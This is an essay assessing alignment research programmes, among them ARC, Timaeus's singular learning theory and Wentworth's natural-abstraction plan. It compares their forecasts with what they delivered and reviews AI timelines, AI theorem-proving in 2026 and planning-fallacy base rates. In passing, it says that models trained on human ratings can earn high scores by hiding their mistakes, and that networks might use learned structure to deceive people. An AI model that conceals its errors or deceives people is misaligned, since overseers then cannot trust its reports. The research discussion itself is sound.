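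|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Beat sampling on wide random networks |
| A way to find structure during training and turn it into advice | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Very little concrete work, though ARC now has definite technical questions |
| A definition of what to reward | Very little recent work, with any tests years away |
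| Anomaly detection (optional) | On the back burner, without a well-defined conjecture |

Anomaly detection, the main application in 2023, has become optional. The researcher writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. This is a larger change than the odds alone suggest. He is also unusually clear about what would count against the plan. He writes that continued failure to find good toy examples for the second ingredient "will be a huge red flag".

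The second ingredient requires watching the network train, because a finished network may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what the program does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, inspecting them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched the structure form might still have a record of it.

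Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. He regards its work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, which he thinks is 20–30% likely. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

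His new figure is at the bottom of his 2023 range, but he may not have become more pessimistic. The new estimate requires ARC to succeed before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and the goals it lists don't include anomaly detection. Both estimates are far more cautious than the better-than-even odds Wentworth gave his plan in 2021, so slow progress has discredited them less.

Christiano also wrote that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, or by about August 2027. This is the closest ARC's forecasts come to a checkpoint. But he didn't say how large the probability was, so he would not be clearly wrong if ARC were still undecided by then.

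### Singular learning theory

Timaeus also studies networks as they train, but it starts from singular learning theory, which describes how learning selects between solutions. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory to describe models in which many different settings of the weights do the same thing, as in neural networks. Wentworth hoped it would supply half of his "grand theorem".

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, *λ*, which measures how precisely a learner must set the weights to get a good result. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) exceeds the minimum by *a*² + *b*². The settings that keep this excess below *ε* form a disc with area π*ε*. Dividing *ε* by 100 makes the disc 100 times smaller. Now suppose the excess is just *a*², so *b* has no effect. The good settings form a strip of width 2√*ε*, and dividing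 *ε* by 100 makes the strip only 10 times smaller.

In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* to the power *λ*. So *λ* is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. In ordinary statistical models *λ* is half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights hardly affect what the network does. The local learning coefficient is *λ* measured around one particular solution. It gives the solution's effective complexity, which may be low even if the network is large.

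A Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples prefers solutions for which this sum is small:

*n* × (average loss) + *λ* log *n*

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a complicated solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its *λ* is higher by 10. At first the learner puts more weight on the simple solution. The complicated one overtakes it when 0.01*n* exceeds 10 log *n*, at about 9,100 examples. Between about 8,600 and 9,600 examples, the weight on the complicated solution rises from 1% to nearly 99%. Such a jump is called a phase transition in singular learning theory.

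Real networks don't learn like this, because gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights instead of considering all of them at once. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still phase transitions of this kind, since both depend on the shape of the loss. In a later review, Kosoy called their agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but said this link was still missing, as was an account of what makes neural network architecture special. With both, she thought, singular learning theory would be the theory of deep learning.

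Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient of a trained network by adding random noise to the weights, while keeping them near their trained values, and measuring how much the loss rises. A small rise means the weights don't need to be precise, so the coefficient is low. Tracking the coefficient during training can reveal changes that don't show up in the loss.

### Timaeus's checkpoints

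In July 2023 Hoogland and colleagues allowed six months for "sanity checks", after which they expected to have a clear idea of whether the approach would work. They listed four ways it could fail. Phase transitions might account for too little of a network's structure, or happen so often that nobody could sort through them. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures that transitions produce might be too isolated to add up to an understanding of the whole. In *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel called the first possibility the strongest criticism they knew of.

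Timaeus reported its progress and set new targets in February 2024 and February 2025. The table uses both reports and what Timaeus's leaders wrote in June 2026.

| Checkpoint | Set | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse transitions in a toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions | July 2023 | January 2024 | Met, mostly before October 2023 |
| Do the same for induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns | July 2023 | January 2024 | Met by February 2024, in a model with 3 million parameters |
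| Do the same for a range of networks, from vision to code | July 2023 | January 2024 | Partly met; the first report covers toy, linear, regression and language models |
| Judge whether automated discovery of circuits (working parts of a network) is feasible | February 2024 | Mid-2024 | No clear verdict by February 2025, when Timaeus expected new techniques that year |
| Apply the tools to GPT-2 | February 2024 | End of 2024 | Scale reached: coefficient estimated in models with billions of parameters |
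| Finish two projects on near-term safety | February 2025 | April 2025 | One on track in early 2025; neither mentioned in June 2026 |
| Show concrete safety improvements in frontier models | February 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | No sign of success by June 2026 |
| Scale to tens of billions of parameters | February 2025 | End of 2025 | Leaders still cited work at "billion-parameter scale" in June 2026 |

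Timaeus revised its hypothesis after early checks. In its first report, it wrote that learning did happen in distinct stages, but that these were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it began to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. The finding weakened one reason for studying them. Wentworth had argued in a comment on the founding post that sudden changes matter most for safety, because people can see gradual ones coming. A slow stage gives people more warning, so finding it early is less valuable.

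The theory did explain some behaviour that the loss alone did not. In one experiment described by Timaeus, small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples. With few training tasks they memorised the tasks, and with many they learned a general method. With an intermediate number they learned the general method first and memorised the tasks later. The learning coefficient of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, until the solution was too complex to learn. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity in the formula therefore also appeared in a real training run.

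Timaeus reported accurate estimates of the coefficient in networks with up to 100 million parameters, but these were simplified linear networks. For the far larger models in its second report, it wrote that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the measurements are right.

Even so, Timaeus reached the fourth step on the scale, a demonstration on trained networks. None of the agent foundations programmes has reached that step with a result that met its own researchers' standard.

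### Whether nearer checkpoints helped

Timaeus met more of its targets than Wentworth did, but short deadlines alone don't explain this. Its founders already had preliminary results on the toy network when they made their plan, and they had mostly or entirely finished two of the four papers in their first report before Timaeus launched. These forecasts resemble Kosoy's announcements of papers that were nearly done. Moving to larger models took difficult engineering, but the researchers already knew what they wanted to measure. The targets for circuit discovery and safety improvements, which needed new methods, slipped even though they were also less than a year away.

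The checkpoints made the forecasts easier to check, but some forecasts were accurate because much of the method already existed. ARC's record fits this explanation. In 2025 it hoped to publish its work on random networks within months, and it published that work in May 2026. It has never set a date for its work on trained networks, for which it still lacks the main idea.

Checkpoints helped the researchers correct themselves. Timaeus learned within months that the transitions it studied were often slow, and ARC's comparison with sampling led it to improve an algorithm it had introduced three years earlier. Wentworth learned much less from his image editor because its failure had too many possible causes.

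A programme can meet a checkpoint and still be about as far from its final goal as before. Measuring the complexity of a billion-parameter model may show when its structure changes, but not whether the model uses the new structure to deceive people. ARC's plan has to begin with estimating the average output of a random network, but ARC expects the rest to be much harder. Neither programme has reached the fifth step, in which people outside it use its work to make an AI system safer.

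Timaeus's leaders drew a similar conclusion. In June 2026 they joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, then called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). The founders wrote that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They blamed this partly on the small size of such groups, and planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Timaeus had started with about $145,000, whereas Resolution announced a $160 million grant a month after its founding, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

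More money may help with engineering, but the founders also described a gap in the theory. They wrote that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in a network's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope other research at Resolution will answer that question. ARC has the same gap, which the researcher who described its plan in 2026 called the most neglected part of the agenda.

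## The time left, and whether AI can do the research

Several of these programmes still lack a main idea, and their researchers have set no date for finding it. How much that matters depends on when AI systems will become too powerful to correct. The researchers have published estimates of when that will happen, and Wentworth has said how soon it would have to be for him to change his plans.

### Wentworth's dates for AGI

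In *The Plan*, Wentworth's median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 10 to 15 years, between 2031 and 2036. He called this a gut estimate, based on how much the previous decade had surprised him. When he reasoned from the details of the technology, he would not have been shocked by another "AI winter", a long slump in progress and investment. But he noted that this kind of reasoning had produced poor predictions for several years.

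A year later he thought deep learning was about one breakthrough short of human-level AI. That breakthrough would have to be as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He put 20–30% on AGI in about five years, or by the end of 2027. He gave perhaps 5–10% to a route that needed no breakthrough, in which someone connects many language models and they become more intelligent by communicating with one another. If neither happened in the next couple of years, he expected AGI to take much longer.

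By December 2024 Wentworth had two estimates instead of one. *The Plan − 2024 Update* made them depend on whether reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 would become able to improve themselves without human help, and not just in narrow ways. If so, he thought that point was probably two to three years away. If not, he thought ten years was reasonable and expected another AI winter within a year or so. His best guess, held without much confidence, was that people were far too excited about these models. Two years later no winter has come, which counts against the ten-year case.

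### The 18 to 24 month rule

In 2021 Wentworth had also said that he would keep concentrating on theory and not change strategy much until only 18 to 24 months remained. He allowed that long for turning whatever he then understood into an emergency solution. Until then, he expected even partial progress on theory to be worth far more than the same effort spent on anything else. He compared himself to someone who wants to build the tallest possible skyscraper but knows only medieval castles. This builder would learn little by piling stones higher, and would do better to study materials and structures and start on the tower only when the deadline was near.

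The rule sets no threshold for how sure he would have to be that so little time was left, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely that is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, almost double its author's previous estimate.

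OpenAI has set a target rather than given a probability. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two months later, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

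The last column of the table shows when 18 to 24 months would remain if each date were right.

| Source of the date | What arrives | When | Wentworth's rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, December 2021 (median) | AGI | 2031 to 2036 | Late 2029 to mid-2035 |
| MIRI's researchers, autumn 2023 (median) | AGI | 2032 | Autumn 2030 to spring 2031 |
| Kosoy, December 2023 | Dangerous AI | "Multiple decades", so 2043 or later | Late 2041 or later |
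| Wentworth, December 2024, short case | AI that improves itself | December 2026 to December 2027 | December 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Wentworth, December 2024, long case | AGI that improves itself | About 2034 | Late 2032 to mid-2033 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | March to September 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 | January 2025 to mid-2026 |
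| Erdil, November 2026 (median) | Full automation | 2040 | 2038 to mid-2039 |

The time to change strategy had already passed by December 2026 for three of these dates. One is Wentworth's own short case, under which the rule might have applied on the day he published it.

By early December 2026, Wentworth had apparently not said whether he thought that point had come. A year earlier, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he wrote that he and Lorell would have to hand some of the work to AI if little time was left. But he expected human understanding to remain the main limit, so they planned to stay with the foundations "until very late in the game". This version contains no number, so nobody can say when it would require them to change course.

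He also has less to fall back on than he expected. In 2021 his emergency plan was to spend a few more months making his algorithms for extracting abstractions efficient, then mainly apply them to interpretability, but at the end of 2025 he still didn't have the algorithms.

In 2026, at least one other theorist was moving to research that looked likely to give results sooner. This specialist in AIXI had bet against fast progress and lost, and wrote that year that very short timelines now seemed more likely than not.

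### What AI proved in 2026

If AI can do the research, a programme might need much less time than its past pace suggests. AI improved very quickly at mathematics during 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported in May that an AI agent had settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and had proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

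By August, OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve ten problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 articles with new results on 6 October. Its models had worked for about three hours on each, or some 2,200 hours in total, slightly more than one person's working year.

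The problems that AI settled in November included some of the best known in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of the same products and differ only in the signs.

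A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only about *n*³ steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid, or several thousand in this case. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

The same month, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The conjecture concerns how much of an input quantum and ordinary computers have to read. For yes-or-no questions, the theorem rules out an exponential advantage for the quantum computer on most inputs.

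After OpenAI's October release, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) said that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Agent foundations researchers should benefit, because they have many theorems to prove.

### Why proofs may not be what is missing

In both of the November cases, people had already stated exactly what to prove. The AI systems did not have to decide what "VP" should mean or whether it was the right thing to study. But most of the unfinished work in agent foundations is making decisions like these. For example, researchers have not agreed on how to define a goal that survives a change in the agent's theory of the world. Wentworth can list the problems that his next foothold should address, but he doesn't yet know what it will look like.

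Anthropic (2026) reports the same limitation of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics. The mathematicians who made it pointed out that most modern research consists of working out what the question is, not solving well-specified problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves." Bessis adds that his second-best theorem takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right.

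*The Plan − 2023 Version* gives an example of how a correct proof about the wrong concept can do harm. Engineers want to be sure that equipment does not leak secret signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the leak and the secret. An eavesdropper then recovers the secret with more complicated statistics. For instance, suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the equipment leaks the square of the secret. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who receives the leak knows whether the secret is 0.

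An AI could supply a correct proof that the correlation is zero, and the equipment would still be insecure. The engineers should have asked for a proof of zero mutual information, which means that the leak reveals nothing about the secret. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions for alignment and thinks finding them is most of the work.

Wentworth also argues that people who don't understand a problem cannot usefully hand it to anyone else, including an AI. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A client who understood a little more would improve the outcome far more than a better expert would. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to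 solve alignment are in the client's position.

Asking repeatedly may not help either, because the client doesn't know what to check and can miss the same faults every round. Wentworth thinks the usual training method makes this worse, because it rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and a model can earn high ratings by hiding its mistakes. He would rather use a model trained only to predict text.

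Tests of recent models partly support him. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters most for Wentworth's argument, because a client who can't judge an AI's answers might hope to have a second AI judge them. Redwood Research likewise found AI strongest on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

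But AI could help the client in the sketch to some extent. If someone stated his request formally, an AI could quickly prove that no three lines in a plane are all perpendicular to one another, and the client would have to reconsider what he wanted. Researchers could use AI in the same way to discard bad definitions. This is the best reply to Wentworth's argument, and some evidence now supports it.

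### How agent foundations researchers have used AI

Kosoy's programme is well placed to benefit from AI, because she stated many of its problems as things to prove. GPT-6 Astra has already improved her regret bound for robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak had given the model a precise target and a partial solution. The client's situation is roughly the opposite.

The best-documented case is the conjecture that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote in August 2025 that the lack of a proof had held them up badly for four months. Their own proof turned out to be wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen say they found the mistake after about 20 hours of work and spent several more days confirming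 it. They then tried to prove the conjecture themselves.

They nearly succeeded in the simplest case, where each of the two observed variables is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, but had no good leads on the general case. They thought an automated prover might prove it "in the next year or two". Lorell obtained his proof with the help of language models in August 2026, less than a year after the mistake became known. This forecast, which was about AI's progress rather than the researchers' own, is one of the few in agent foundations to have come true this early.

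People using AI also made the theorem much more useful by reducing its constant from 1,771 to below 7. If a stochastic latent's errors total 0.01 bits, the theorem now guarantees a deterministic latent with less than 0.07 bits of error, instead of almost 18. A computer calculation has shown that the constant must be greater than 2, so little room for improvement remains.

The discussion of the new proof provided the most direct support for the reply to Wentworth. The theorem limits only the total error, so a deterministic latent could have less redundancy error than the stochastic one but more mediation error. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem in which the deterministic latent had to be at least as good a mediator. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. In it, *X* is a fair coin toss and *Y* is an unreliable copy of *X*. The stochastic latent reveals *X* one time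 in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank.

This latent mediates very poorly, but slightly better than one that is always blank. A deterministic latent has no randomness of its own, so it can't reveal something only one time in a hundred. To mediate at least as well, it has to distinguish some outcomes every time, which makes its redundancy error at least a hundred times as large. If the stochastic latent revealed *X* one time in a thousand, the factor would be a thousand, so no constant factor is large enough. The contributor accepted that the stronger version was false and began to look for a weaker one.

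Other attempts went less well. One person spent about two weeks getting a model to work on the original conjecture. The model produced an argument for a similar result, then found and repaired dozens of flaws in it. The person gave up after another week of trying to get a checkable version. Someone else used AI to extend the theorem to any number of observed variables, read the formal statement and was satisfied with it, but later noticed that the proof covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. The proof checker had accepted the proof because it was valid for the statement as written. Further work fixed the problem, but this is the kind of mistake to expect if Wentworth's argument is right, and only someone who knew what the theorem was for could have caught it.

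Researchers have also not yet learned much about natural latents from Lorell's proof. A reader suggested two possible reasons why such a simple statement needs such an ugly proof. Either an intermediate theory that would make the proof short is missing, or the conjecture itself is unnatural. It would be useful to know which is right, but Lorell had no idea. Benjamin Friedman makes a related point about OpenAI's results in Proofs and Prompts. He believes theorems that a proof checker has confirmed, but he regards this as trust in an authority until he has studied the proofs himself.

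### How much time AI could save

On the five-step scale of delivery, AI now clearly speeds up the second step, theorems. It can also help with the third, efficient algorithms, when the problem is as well defined as Kosoy and Pathak's was. It helps with the first step mainly by showing that a proposed definition or conjecture fails. Researchers still have to propose the next one, and decide whether a definition that hasn't failed captures what they meant.

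How much time faster proofs save a programme depends on what was holding it up. Wentworth and Lorell say the missing proof took up most of four months. An instant proof would have saved them only about a twelfth of the four years between the 2021 plan and the 2025 update, though faster proofs of other results would have saved more. For most of that time Wentworth lacked the right concepts, and by the end of 2025 his main work was again a search for new ones. One person who had put a lot of AI effort into the conjecture doubted that it was particularly important for the wider programme. If AI makes proofs easier to get, researchers may turn to problems that are easy to state, whether or not those matter most.

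Kosoy could save more time. A model that can prove VP ≠ VNP might settle many of her questions about regret and computation in days, and negative answers would be almost as useful as positive ones. But the parts of her plan about a user's goals and how to pick out the user among all the computations in the universe are still partly informal. She would have to finish defining them before a model could prove anything about them.

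*The Plan − 2025 Update* leaves room for AI to do some of the work later. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* goes further, arguing that unfinished theory is worth having even if AI arrives long before anyone completes it. AI systems could take over the work, and the judgement of today's researchers would help people ask for the right things. This is a good reason to continue, especially with definitions, which would make the requests more precise. It also lowers the standard for being on time, because researchers would only need to understand the problem well enough to recognise a solution. No programme's researchers have said how anyone could tell when they had reached that point.

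## How far the forecasts should be discounted

Someone who reads that a research plan will take eight years has to decide how many years to add. Records of other people's forecasts can help, although none covers work much like agent foundations.

### What happened to similar forecasts

People who commit the planning fallacy expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this on 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. On average, the students predicted they would hand it in after 33.9 days, but they took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could.

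The forecasts were still informative. Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so lengthening such forecasts makes more sense than ignoring them. The students' confidence was less reliable. In a second study, of everyday tasks, students felt 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time but finished only 37% of them on time. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work.

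Buehler and colleagues also looked at how people can remember missing past predictions and still trust the next one. Students who finished late tended to blame causes they considered temporary and specific to that task. Wentworth gave reasons of this kind for not having his algorithms in 2022, citing too many conferences and too much time spent on training. These reasons may well be true, but a forecaster should expect different interruptions next year.

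One exercise did remove the bias. The students worked out when they would finish an assignment if they kept to their usual habits, then described how that could happen. Their average prediction rose to 7.0 days, which matched the average time they took. But the typical error was 1.9 days, against 1.8 for students who had not done the exercise, because some who did it were now too pessimistic. Outsiders who saw other students' plans or past records also overshot, predicting 8.5 days for work that took 6.8. A correction factor can therefore make a group of forecasts right on average without making the typical forecast more accurate, and critics of a research programme can discount its forecasts too much.

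These tasks took days or weeks, and the students knew the work could be done. Nobody knows whether a theory of agents can be completed, so a factor of 1.6 is probably too low for agent foundations.

Mathematical conjectures are closer in subject to agent foundations. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports on a list that the forecasting group AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. On the curve fitted to that list, half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after someone posed them. An open conjecture has about a 5% chance of being resolved within any eight years, however long people have already worked on it.

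As Bergal points out, people may remember a conjecture because it was especially hard, which would make the half-life too long for ordinary problems. It could also be too long for agent foundations, where researchers choose some of their problems because they look tractable. On the other hand, it could be too short, because much of agent foundations lacks the exact statements that every conjecture on the list has.

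The list also predates AI that can do mathematics. On the fitted curve, an old conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any one year. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial equations that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The old rate probably no longer applies to exactly stated problems, though it may still apply to finding the right way to state a problem.

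The largest record of research overruns comes from medicine. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* (Shadbolt, Naufal et al., 2023) compares the planned and actual length of 2,542 surgical trials. It found that 20.4% finished on time. Half finished late, and the median late trial took 66.7% longer than planned. Another 21.5% were abandoned, and the rest were still running after their planned end.

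Averages over finished projects leave out the projects that never finished. A quarter of the late trials took more than 2.4 times as long as planned. Multiplying every planned duration by 2.4 would still have been too optimistic for 42% of all the trials, and most of that 42% never finished. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, a newer paper on drug research, reports that 24.3% of studies were completed by the original due date.

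Doctoral research is more open-ended than a trial, which follows a known method and whose main difficulty is often finding enough patients. *What Took Them So Long?* (van de Schoot, Yerkes and colleagues, 2013) found that the Dutch doctoral graduates in its survey needed about 60 months, some ten months more than planned. This 20% overrun leaves out the roughly one quarter of Dutch candidates who never finish. Doctoral students can also drop a chapter if they run short of time, whereas someone who needs a theory before AI becomes too powerful to correct may not be able to drop the hard part.

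### An overrun for Wentworth's eight years

Wentworth's private estimate of eight years ran from December 2021 to the end of 2029. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* he reported that he and Lorell would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. If "on track" meant finishing by the end of 2029, they had five years left for work that would take 15 to 20 years at their current pace. Adding the three years already spent gives a total of 18 to 23 years, or 2.3 to 2.9 times the original estimate.

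He may have meant something looser, such as finishing within the ten years that his long case allowed before AGI. If so, 30 to 40 years of work remained at the current pace, and the total would be 33 to 43 years, about four to five times the estimate.

Both calculations assume that the pace stays constant and that someone three times as productive finishes in a third of the time. The second assumption is doubtful when progress depends on a new idea. The multiplier was also a gut estimate by the people doing the work, so it may be too low for the same reason that the eight-year estimate was.

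There is one good reason to think the calculated overrun is too large. Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that nearly everything else in agent foundations becomes much easier once there is a usable definition of abstraction. If he is right, most of the delay comes at the start, and stretching the whole plan in proportion overstates the overrun. By the end of 2025, however, he was still looking for the next major idea about abstraction.

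### The chance of finishing first

A late plan can still succeed if AI arrives even later. To estimate the chance of this, let *m* be the median time the research will take and *n* the median time until AI arrives. The estimate assumes that both times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, because lognormal times are never negative and are occasionally extremely long.

The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the outcome. With a spread of 0.6, about two-thirds of outcomes fall between the median divided by 1.8 and the median times 1.8. A project with a median of ten years would then have about a two-thirds chance of taking between 5.5 and 18 years.

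If the two times are independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve. Its mean is ln(*n*/*m*), and its standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. The research finishes first when this difference is positive, so:

*P*(research finishes first) = Φ(ln(*n*/*m*) / 0.85)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. In 2021 Wentworth privately expected to need eight years, and the middle of his range for AGI was 12.5 years. The natural logarithm of 12.5/8 is 0.45. Dividing that by 0.85 gives 0.53, and Φ(0.53) is about 70%.

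| Median for the research | Median for AI | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.6 | Spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years (his private estimate, 2021) | 12.5 years | 85% | 70% | 62% |
| 17.5 years (work left at the end of 2024) | 10 years (his long case) | 9% | 25% | 35% |
| 17.5 years (work left at the end of 2024) | 2.5 years (his short case) | Below 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

The spread of 0.6 is an assumption. It is wider than the spread of about 0.44 implied by the late surgical trials, because theory should be harder to predict than surgery. A wider spread moves every result closer to 50%, so the less anyone knows about either time, the better a plan that is behind looks.

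Wentworth had already allowed for some delay when he published his better than even odds. The formula gives even odds when the two medians are equal, so he must have expected the research to take less than 12.5 years. He therefore allowed for an overrun of at most 1.6 times, about the same as the psychology students' overrun. If he had used 20.5 years, the midpoint of the 18 to 23 years calculated above, the formula would have given a 28% chance.

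By the end of 2024 he had two possible dates for AI, so the plan's overall chance of finishing in time is a weighted average of its chances under each. He thought the later date more likely. If he gave it a two-thirds probability, the overall chance was about 17%. AI has progressed rapidly since then, so the plan's chance under the earlier date should now get more weight.

If AI helps with the research, the date the theory is finished and the date AI arrives are no longer independent, because faster AI progress brings both forward. This correlation does not by itself help a plan that is behind. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same medians, the 25% in the table falls to about 18%, because AI also tends to arrive early in the futures where the research finishes unusually early.

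If AI halved the remaining 17.5 years of research, the chance would rise from 25% to 56% in the long case, but only from 1% to 7% in the short case. For a 50% chance in the short case, AI would have to make the work seven times faster, on average, from the start. If AI helped only in the last of the two and a half years, it would have to make that year's work 16 times faster. AI may already speed up some proofs that much, but it has not done so for the search for concepts, which has held Wentworth up longest.

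### Different discounts for different claims

The discount should depend on what was forecast, because researchers delivered nearly finished papers much more reliably than methods that needed a new idea. The discounts in the table are rough judgements based on a few cases.

| What the researcher promises | What happened in the past | Reasonable discount |
|---|---|---|
| A paper with its main proof done | A paper that Kosoy expected "very soon" took five months; two more appeared the year after she announced them | A few extra months |
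| A proof of an exactly stated theorem | Harwood and Gillen gave AI "the next year or two" for one, and it took less than a year | Little or none, if capable AI works on it; the statement may turn out false |
| An algorithm that needs a new idea | Wentworth's algorithms were still missing after more than seven times the period he forecast | Ignore the date until someone has the idea |
| An application to real systems | Wentworth's image editor failed; Timaeus showed no safety improvements in frontier models by its deadline | At least two to three times as long, with a substantial chance of never |
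| A change in the whole field | Alignment research did not turn mainly to decoding networks, and Wentworth gave up hope of a shared paradigm | Lower the probability instead of moving the date |

Multiplying a forecast's timeline does not account for the chance that the event never happens. Tripling Wentworth's one-to-two-year forecast for the field would make it three to six years, although he no longer expected the change at all. For forecasts like that, it is better to ask how likely the event is and who could bring it about.

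A long plan usually contains several of these promises, and the one that takes longest to fulfil tends to determine when the plan finishes. Wentworth's eight-year plan covered concepts, algorithms and applications. If the missing concept takes ten years to find, the plan will overrun no matter how quickly AI could prove theorems about it.

### Who publishes forecasts, and who stops

Published forecasts would probably be too optimistic even if researchers as a group were not. Suppose a problem will take 20 years, and five capable people honestly guess 8, 14, 20, 29 and 50 years. The person who guesses 8 is the most likely to spend a career on it and publish a plan. The other four work on something else, so readers see only the most optimistic guess.

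Projects also drop out of the record when they fail. Buehler and colleagues' average left out four students who hadn't finished when record-keeping stopped two semesters later. If each of the four had taken 240 days, the average for the whole group would have been about 75 days instead of 55.5. In agent foundations, a count of MIRI's published results up to 2020 would leave out the tiling agents paper that Soares had promised.

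Reports of AI's success in mathematics also tend to leave out the failures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He was talking about the models of that spring, and AI has since solved much harder problems. But anyone who wants to know how often AI will settle a new conjecture still needs to know how many attempts failed.

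Some theorists who set dates for their work also judge their own progress. *Research Agenda*, a plan to build AI models of the world that people can inspect, quotes its author's forecast from the end of 2023. He set a "semi-arbitrary deadline" of 2030 for a robust solution to alignment, and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. He later wrote that he was "pretty satisfied" with how this was going, and cited a high-level plan of attack. A high-level plan may be real progress, but it reaches the first step on the scale of delivery only if it contains a precise definition.

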